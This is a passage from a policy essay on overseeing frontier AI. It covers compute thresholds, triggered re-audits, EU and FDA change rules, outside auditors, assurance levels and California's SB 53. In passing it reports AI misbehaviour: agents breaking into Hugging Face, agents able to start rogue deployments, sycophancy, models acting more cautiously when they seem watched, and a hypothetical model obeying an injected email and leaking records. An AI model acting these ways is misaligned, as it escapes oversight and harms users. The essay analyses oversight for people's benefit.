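where a token is a word or part of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further, and which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of maths and programming. As developers learn to do more with the same computing power, a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant for.

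The AI Act allows for this. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act within three months.

### The parts of dynamic oversight

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should remain valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. Each certificate would list its validity conditions, such as the version of the model, its safety settings and the ways customers can reach it, and would define what counts as a material change. If a condition failed, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation company must apply to amend its approval if its activities change so that it no longer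 meets the requirements. But AI developers may update their systems far more often, and the effects can be subtle or emerge gradually.

Hashes make some validity conditions easy to check. The auditor records hashes of the weights, standing instructions, list of tools and filter settings, and a program regularly compares them with hashes of what the developer is currently running. The developer also has to show that the hashed files are the ones that serve its customers, which is a separate technical problem. The program detects any change, even a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions, so somebody has to decide which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on this yet. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to count as material, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent for a change in capability.

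An oversight program should compare each new version of a model with the version the auditor last examined in full, rather than with the previous version. Suppose a review is due whenever the share of harmful requests that the model refuses drops by at least one percentage point. If the program compares each version only with the previous one, a developer could make four updates that each lower the refusal rate by half a point, for a total drop of two points, without triggering a review.

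Findings should also have an expiry date, in case nobody notices a relevant change. The date has to be soon, because even specialists misjudge how fast AI is advancing. On 14 January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative.

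How often to check part of an AI system or its developer's practices depends on how fast that part changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment of governance, safety culture and information security every six or twelve months. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts, such as the model's responses, its configuration and how people use it. New evidence should also trigger a review. METR's confidence in its review of Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, so a major incident would be a reason to reopen that review.

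Automated checks have to be sensitive enough to catch a real decline without constantly raising false alarms. Suppose a model refused 99% of a certain kind of harmful request when the auditor tested it. Every night, a program sends the model 1,000 new requests of this kind and alerts the auditor if the model complies with 20 or more. If the refusal rate hasn't changed, the model will comply with about ten a night on average, and will reach 20 by chance about once in 300 nights. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 97%, the program has about a 98% chance of raising the alarm on the first night. If the rate drops only to 98%, the chance is just over half on any one night, but about 90% within three nights. Setting the alarm at 15 would catch small declines sooner, but would also cause about 30 false alarms a year.

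Such a program would have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o only if someone had thought to measure it. A model that recognises the nightly requests as a test may also behave better on them than with customers.

Finally, the standards need a revision procedure that sets out who may propose a change, when it takes effect and what happens to existing findings. METR provided a small example in January 2026, when it replaced its task suite and published the old and new estimates side by side, along with the data. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon hardly changed over the whole period, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to about 131. Readers could see that this drop came from the new suite, not from a sudden acceleration in progress.

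### How long a change waits for review

If audits take place at regular intervals and a system is equally likely to change at any time, the wait between a change and the next audit ranges from zero to the full interval and averages half of it. With annual audits, the average wait is six months.

Capabilities can grow a lot in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months the horizon grows by a factor of

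2^(t / 3.6)

A year contains 3.33 doublings, which makes the growth about tenfold.

| Time between reviews | Average wait | Growth in time horizon over the average wait | Growth from one review to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

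A regulator that wanted no more than one doubling between reviews would have to hold them at least every 3.6 months.

These figures describe the best models available at each date. A model already in use does not get ten times better by itself, although new tools and further training can improve it. The table therefore applies mainly to audits of a whole company, which may be running much more capable models in December than the auditor saw in January.

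The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 8 to 13 each year. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

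The amount of progress behind a tenfold increase in time horizon varies, and the increase does not mean that danger has grown tenfold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best public models are now well past the 2 to 30 minute range, so this finding is no reason to discount the current growth.

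### One model under annual and triggered review

In a hypothetical case, an auditor certifies a customer-service model on 1 January 2027. The model refuses 99% of harmful requests, can only read and write text, and has had no serious incidents. On 1 March the developer fine-tunes it on past conversations to make it more obliging, and the refusal rate drops to 97%. On 1 June the developer gives it a tool for looking up customer records and sending emails. On 1 September a customer finds that the model has followed an instruction hidden in an incoming email and sent out another customer's records.

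| Event | Under annual audits | Under triggered review |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, 1 March | The auditor first examines it on 1 January 2028, 306 days later | The hash of the weights no longer matches, so the finding on refusals lapses the same day. The nightly test almost certainly raises an alarm, and the auditor repeats the full tests |
| New tool, 1 June | 214 days later | The "text only" condition fails. The auditor tests the model with the tool before customers can use it |
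| Incident, 1 September | 122 days later | The developer has to report it within days. The auditor suspends the approval of the tool and reads the logs |

Under annual audits, the model's certificate stays valid for ten months after the finding on refusals stops being true. By the time the auditor returns, the model has changed twice, and it is hard to tell whether the fine-tune, the new tool or both led to the leak. Under triggered review, the developer has committed to a copy of the model after each change, so the auditor can replay the email on the January, March and June versions. The test may show that the fine-tune made the model more willing to obey strangers, while the tool let it do something harmful. In that case, a review of the tool alone could have missed the danger, just as OpenAI's separate tests of each change missed their combined effect.

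Triggered review takes more of auditors' time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each review took three weeks, auditors would have spent 15 weeks of that year on a single model. Developers would also be tempted to describe their changes as minor. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a trigger that relied on the company's judgment would probably have missed it, even with the company acting in good faith. A trigger based on comparing hashes would not depend on anyone's judgment.

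Emergency repairs need an exception to prior review. When OpenAI rewrote the model's instructions on that Sunday night, it changed a deployed system without outside review, but waiting for an auditor would have prolonged the harm. One sensible rule would let a developer return to any version an auditor has already approved, or tighten a safeguard, and have the change reviewed afterwards.

### Approving changes in advance

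US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise some changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device, a requirement that suits pacemakers better than software that is regularly improved with new data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

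For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan would specify the test images in advance, and the maker could release the retrained version only if it found at least as many fractures as the previous version, with no more false alarms. If the FDA had authorised the program only for adults, the plan would not cover using it on children.

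This guidance, dated 18 August 2025, is the current final version. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and the modifications that still require a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard reminder that guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties. But the plans themselves have a statutory basis, because Congress wrote them into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022.

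Change control plans work best when the manufacturer can list the changes beforehand and everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer. These conditions often hold for a fracture detector, but much less often for a general-purpose chatbot. If a plan for GPT-4o had allowed OpenAI to train on user feedback as long as its usual tests came out well, the plan would have permitted the April update.

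### The EU's rules on modification and monitoring

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system (the company that puts it on the market) must first carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and safety components in medical devices. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented beforehand do not count as substantial.

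This resembles the American plan, except that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve its list of planned changes.

The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires providers to monitor AI systems after release. They have to collect and analyse performance data "throughout their lifetime" to evaluate whether the systems still comply, but the providers themselves hold this evidence.

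The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
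| New assessment after a substantial modification | Outside the postponed sections, but depends on them |
| Monitoring after release | Outside the postponed sections, but depends on them |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the monitoring duty in Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. That seems formally right, because the omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act and Article 72 is in none of them. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems the duty could cover.

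The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product reaches the market, and the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) retains this exemption. Article 72 would therefore not apply to a model that a company was still testing internally, as OpenAI was doing when its models broke into Hugging Face.

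Under the omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells its first unit of a hiring program on 1 December 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years. This exemption saves companies from rebuilding finished products, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone when a significant change would make it safer.

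### The case for rules that stay put

The omnibus also shows how companies can lose out when rules change. It took effect six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August. A company that had spent two years preparing for that date had paid for work that its slower competitors could now put off until the end of 2027. Legal certainty matters most for slow and expensive decisions. A company designing a product in 2026 for sale in 2028 needs to know which rules the product will have to meet.

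A moving standard can also treat similar companies differently. If one developer gets its certificate in March and another with an equally capable model applies in September, after the regulator has tightened the tests, the second may have to delay its release for months. Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector with reliable records can check whether a training run exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold. But experts hired by each side can dispute whether a fine-tune was a "material change", and a court may hesitate to fine a company that could not have known the answer in advance.

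The most serious objection is that people who can update a standard can also weaken it. A parliament has to vote in public to relax a statute, but a technical committee might relax a test in an annex that few people read outside the companies that have to pass it. In one small example, the original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans, and the omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. The European Union cited flexibility for providers as a reason, and the change may be harmless, but it is one item in a long list of amendments.

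OpenAI's decision to release the April update is another argument for fixed rules. Its staff had discretion, and they chose to launch after seeing good results from users, despite the unease of some expert testers. A firm rule blocking any release while testers have unresolved objections might have stopped them. OpenAI later made a similar commitment, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good.

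One reply to these objections is to fix the goals and let the methods change. A legislature could decide that a model must not give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, and let a regulator choose the test questions and passing marks. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and nobody could abandon the goal without a public vote. A test that is too easy can still weaken the goal in practice, so the regulator would have to show from time to time that the test still catches models known to be dangerous.

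The EU already divides the work in roughly this way. The AI Act sets out the requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical standards. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply. The standards were supposed to be the adjustable part of the system, but they have moved more slowly than the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. By then the legislature had already amended the Act, partly because the standards were late. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

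In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the omnibus mostly gave the EU more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems unchanged. People who want stricter rules also have reason to worry about the delay, because it changes when companies have to comply without settling whether the requirements are any good.

The regulator can protect equal treatment by announcing a new standard with reasonable notice, applying it to every company from the same day, and recording on each certificate which version the model passed. A company certified in March would then have to meet the stricter tests on the same date as its competitors. If an urgent danger left no time for notice, the regulator could still apply the new standard to everyone from the same day.

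The usual proposal for preventing standards from being quietly weakened is a public log of every change. Each entry would give the old wording, the new wording, the reason, the evidence and the name of the person who requested the change. If the regulator published a hash of each version, anyone who had kept a copy could prove that the record was later altered. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar public tracker for audits, showing each company's stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

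A log makes weakening visible but doesn't prevent it. Somebody also needs the power to object, as the European Parliament and the Council have when the Commission wants to move the compute threshold. A regulator could go further and make loosening slower than tightening, so that it can lower a limit on dangerous behaviour at once but must allow time for objections before raising it. A limit that proves needlessly strict would then stay in force some months longer than it should.

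## Audits by outside experts

When a rule sends a finding back for review, someone competent and independent has to review it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe how outside experts could audit a frontier developer. The auditor would use non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The design is for companies whose models are at most a year behind the best available and whose weights are secret.

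Brundage, the proposal's lead author and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls it a think tank that isn't trying to be the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits. He therefore has a stake in the idea, but not mainly in selling audits.

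### From scope to published summary

Suppose a developer agrees to an outside audit. The developer and the auditor first sign a contract that sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with weights and data, and harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The auditor writes down its questions, measures and passing marks before it sees any results. It can still widen the scope later, because otherwise the company could steer it away from the worst problems.

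The auditor then gets access on the developer's premises or through monitored laptops. The auditor also receives versions of the models with the safety filters switched off, to see what would happen if the filters failed. The developer promises not to look at the auditor's test questions or train on them. If the developer withholds something without a good reason, the auditor counts that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

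The auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests. For example, it might pick 12 at random from the 40 safety tests the developer reported before its last release. If the developer misreported four of the 40, the auditor has a 78% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer misreported only one, the chance is 30%. The auditor also attacks the models with its own methods and checks that they are the ones customers use.

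Records and interviews show whether the company follows its own rules. If its policy says that the head of safety must approve every release, the auditor asks for the approvals and may find one dated two days after the model went public. Only the people involved can say whether somebody filed a form late or skipped the review. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving it none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

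The company sees the draft findings at an agreed point and can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. The final record includes the company's objections and the auditor's replies. METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed a similar process. METR reviewed the 11 February version and the revised version it received from Anthropic on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differ. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's report on automated research, so readers can see which of METR's opinions changed.

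The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full audit report. The public gets a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes about redactions to arbitration.

### The four assurance levels

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and readers need to know how much confidence it justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

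| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | One system through a programming interface, in several versions, with its written reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says about its practices, and that it has disclosed all relevant systems | The system has no glaring problems that standard tests would reveal | Yes |
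| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deliberately deceiving it | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules, in the areas examined | Expected by mid-2026; pilots since January have had parts of it |
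| AAL-3, high: years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any person, system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed large training runs, and has probably not concealed much else | Perhaps early 2027, if investment began soon after January 2026 |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | The company is complying, even if it would cheat given the chance | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

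The lower two levels are meant to find mistakes and sloppiness, and the upper two are also meant to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer. Auditors can already do it, and it gives customers and investors more information than a company's self-assessment. Demanding more than auditors can deliver would encourage them to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to soon reach AAL-2, where auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. This group could be defined as companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

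Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how much the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor writing in August would probably have repeated the company's count of three intrusions, because it would have relied on the company's own search. An AAL-2 auditor could have sampled the transcripts, but random sampling is a poor way to find one missing incident.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 mainly lack a way to show that the auditor has seen everything. An employee can disable a filter in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Ruling this out would require a complete account of the company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would show up as a gap, and monitoring that a dishonest company could not tamper with. It would also require secure ways to test secret models. Researchers had tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute by January 2026, but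 only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing power, which needs no new technology.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 of AI services just to analyse the evidence from a single incident, the break-in at Hugging Face.

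### Why the audit covers the whole company

A model can pass every test while the company that built it remains dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit of the public version of ChatGPT would not have covered the break-in. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole.

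Developers run many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still answer ten harmless-looking questions from ten accounts, and the combined answers may provide the same help. Or a company may protect its public service well but its training computers poorly, so that a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

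The auditor therefore studies the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. If the company cannot say what a tenth of its chips did in March, it may have lost track of its own work or be hiding a model. AVERI has argued for auditing organisations since its launch, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws* in April. However, there is no standard way to combine test scores, hardware records and interviews into one judgment about a company, so two competent auditors could weigh the same evidence differently.

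### How outside assessment works today

In January 2026 most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. Even the pilots with METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, gave evaluators little more access. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the pilots had involved tests through a programming interface, a few internal documents, the models' written reasoning, versions trained not to refuse requests, one staff interview and some private assurances from the company.

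METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company releases a model.

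METR had more control over publication than under some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for the company's approval. This time the companies could redact their own confidential information but could not veto the report, and they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. However, until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the pilot without the public knowing, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

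Access widened again in the autumn. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

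The time auditors spend on site varies a lot. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was supposed to involve two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after gaps in the data emerged. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in coverage, and OpenAI then widened the coverage.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. It doesn't depend on developers for money, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, and sometimes gets only a few days to do so. Together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it has found safety problems that developers fixed before release. It publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, though still a limited amount.

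These arrangements don't fit neatly into the four levels. Brundage and colleagues suggest an embedded team as one route to AAL-3, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors who stay for years, funding from outside the company, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Financial auditing shows the risk of an auditor needing to keep its client happy. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had an incentive to please Enron and could audit work it had helped to design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the collapse, reduced such conflicts, but audit firms still depended on the companies that paid them.

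Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that fees never depend on the findings, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer it has audited. They also propose keeping auditing separate from consulting. Other industries often limit any one client to 10 or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, so this limit may be unrealistic until auditors have other kinds of business.

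It would be better if someone other than the audited company paid for the audit. The money could come from insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk, from a levy on the industry, or from a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these options works and did not recommend one, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* noted that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had selected, and proposed a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

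Even if someone else paid, the auditor would still depend on the company for access. METR says openly that it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions because it needed good working relationships with companies. It also says that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and each choice may have been reasonable, but all of them favoured the companies. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to make them.

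Embedding auditors may create another kind of dependence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks, make friends, and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues point out that American regulators already use embedded overseers for nuclear plants and the most important banks. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those overseers have a regulator's powers, while METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation.

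### Secrets and redactions

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

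An auditor with several clients is an attractive target, because a break-in could expose all of them. Auditors can reduce this danger by working on the company's premises, so that the most valuable files never leave the building. Companies can also divide sensitive material among several auditors. Businesses negotiating a merger use "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Such measures protect against theft reasonably well, but they don't settle how much the auditor may tell the public.

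The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

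Chiodo thinks a company that begins by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised the company would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects commercial and political interests to decide what the company redacts.

METR's statement about the redactions helps only readers who already trust METR. The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it. Another expert might interpret it differently but can't see it. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, a second auditor with the same access could repeat the main steps, which would be a stronger safeguard than a list of what is missing.

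### Box-ticking and the shortage of experts

Auditors may check what is easy to check instead of what matters. In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has repeatedly raised concerns about careless work and box-checking that risks missing deeper problems. The public also tends to believe that a clean financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

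Brundage and colleagues want standards to specify what an audit must achieve and leave auditors free to choose the tests. Their model is security testing, in which hired experts attack a system as a real intruder would and report how they got in. Each report would state its assurance level, so that nobody mistakes a three-week check for proof that the company is honest. But auditors could choose easy tests, and companies would have a reason to prefer auditors who did, so this freedom is safe only if somebody inspects the auditors' work.

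Outside experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Chiodo believes an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it doesn't understand. Few evaluators could staff such a team alone.

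A lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply people to examine records and interview staff, and universities could supply researchers with the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues think this could provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but far too few people to audit every frontier developer at the highest level.

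AI can also do some of the reading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million pieces of files. METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes in its report as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson ask how the investigators could know that their AI was telling them the truth about the agents under investigation. An auditor could test its AI agents by hiding known incidents in the logs and counting how many they report, much as researchers test auditing methods on models with planted objectives.

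### Methods that lag behind the models

Some critics, including Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, think the field is talking about verification and audits too early. In financial auditing, a company makes standardised statements and the auditor checks them. AI companies make no such statements about the risk of losing control of their systems, and there are no settled ways to measure that risk. Cotra argues that if the evidence is also secret, other researchers cannot develop the standards that auditors would need.

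Brundage and colleagues concede part of this, saying that companies' claims are often too vague to verify and that no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They propose starting with modest audits and improving the methods through practice. That seems reasonable for checking security, record-keeping and whether a company follows its own release policy, where auditors can draw on decades of experience. It is less convincing for detecting hidden objectives, because behavioural tests have limits that practice alone may not remove.

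Recent models are also harder to test. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this no longer happens with newer models.

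This could be a problem for embedded auditors, because the model may treat them as employees and behave more cautiously. Chiodo recommends sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations don't help anticipate new problems. An auditor could sample the model's behavior and also try to anticipate new problems, and could run some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

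### Auditing the auditors

A developer that can choose among auditors may choose a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want a body for AI similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations. It could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access. If the two teams disagree about whether a company followed its release policy, at least one of the audits needs a closer look.

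The industry could influence the overseer. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose giving many of the seats on the overseer's board to people from outside both AI and auditing, funding the overseer from several sources, and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members.

Until such a body exists, evaluators have to set their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR, AVERI, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. In its first standard, AEF-1, the forum asks evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, any limits on their access and right to publish, and any conflicts of interest. Membership is voluntary, and disclosure does not show that an evaluation was done well.

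Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and sees a giant loophole in the White House accord. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited assurance services for AI and would probably gain from an accreditation rule. The question is still fair, because a pledge to work with outside auditors means little if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

Stricter oversight could also deter good auditors. A small non-profit that publishes a critical report might face a lawsuit from a developer whose share price has fallen, so it could reasonably decide to avoid the riskiest companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They would keep this protection narrow so that the developer and the auditor cannot both escape liability when an audited model causes harm.

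## Laws that license or require outside verifiers

Frontier developers mostly submit to outside examination voluntarily. Illinois is the only American state that will require outside audits, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and leave state officials to act on the information. California has also begun to regulate outside verifiers, but doesn't require developers to hire them.

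### What California makes developers disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, mainly covers "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's and about 30 times the amount used to train DeepSeek's V3.

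The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

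A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. But the legislature left the content to the company, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. A developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore release a model under the looser framework before disclosing the change.

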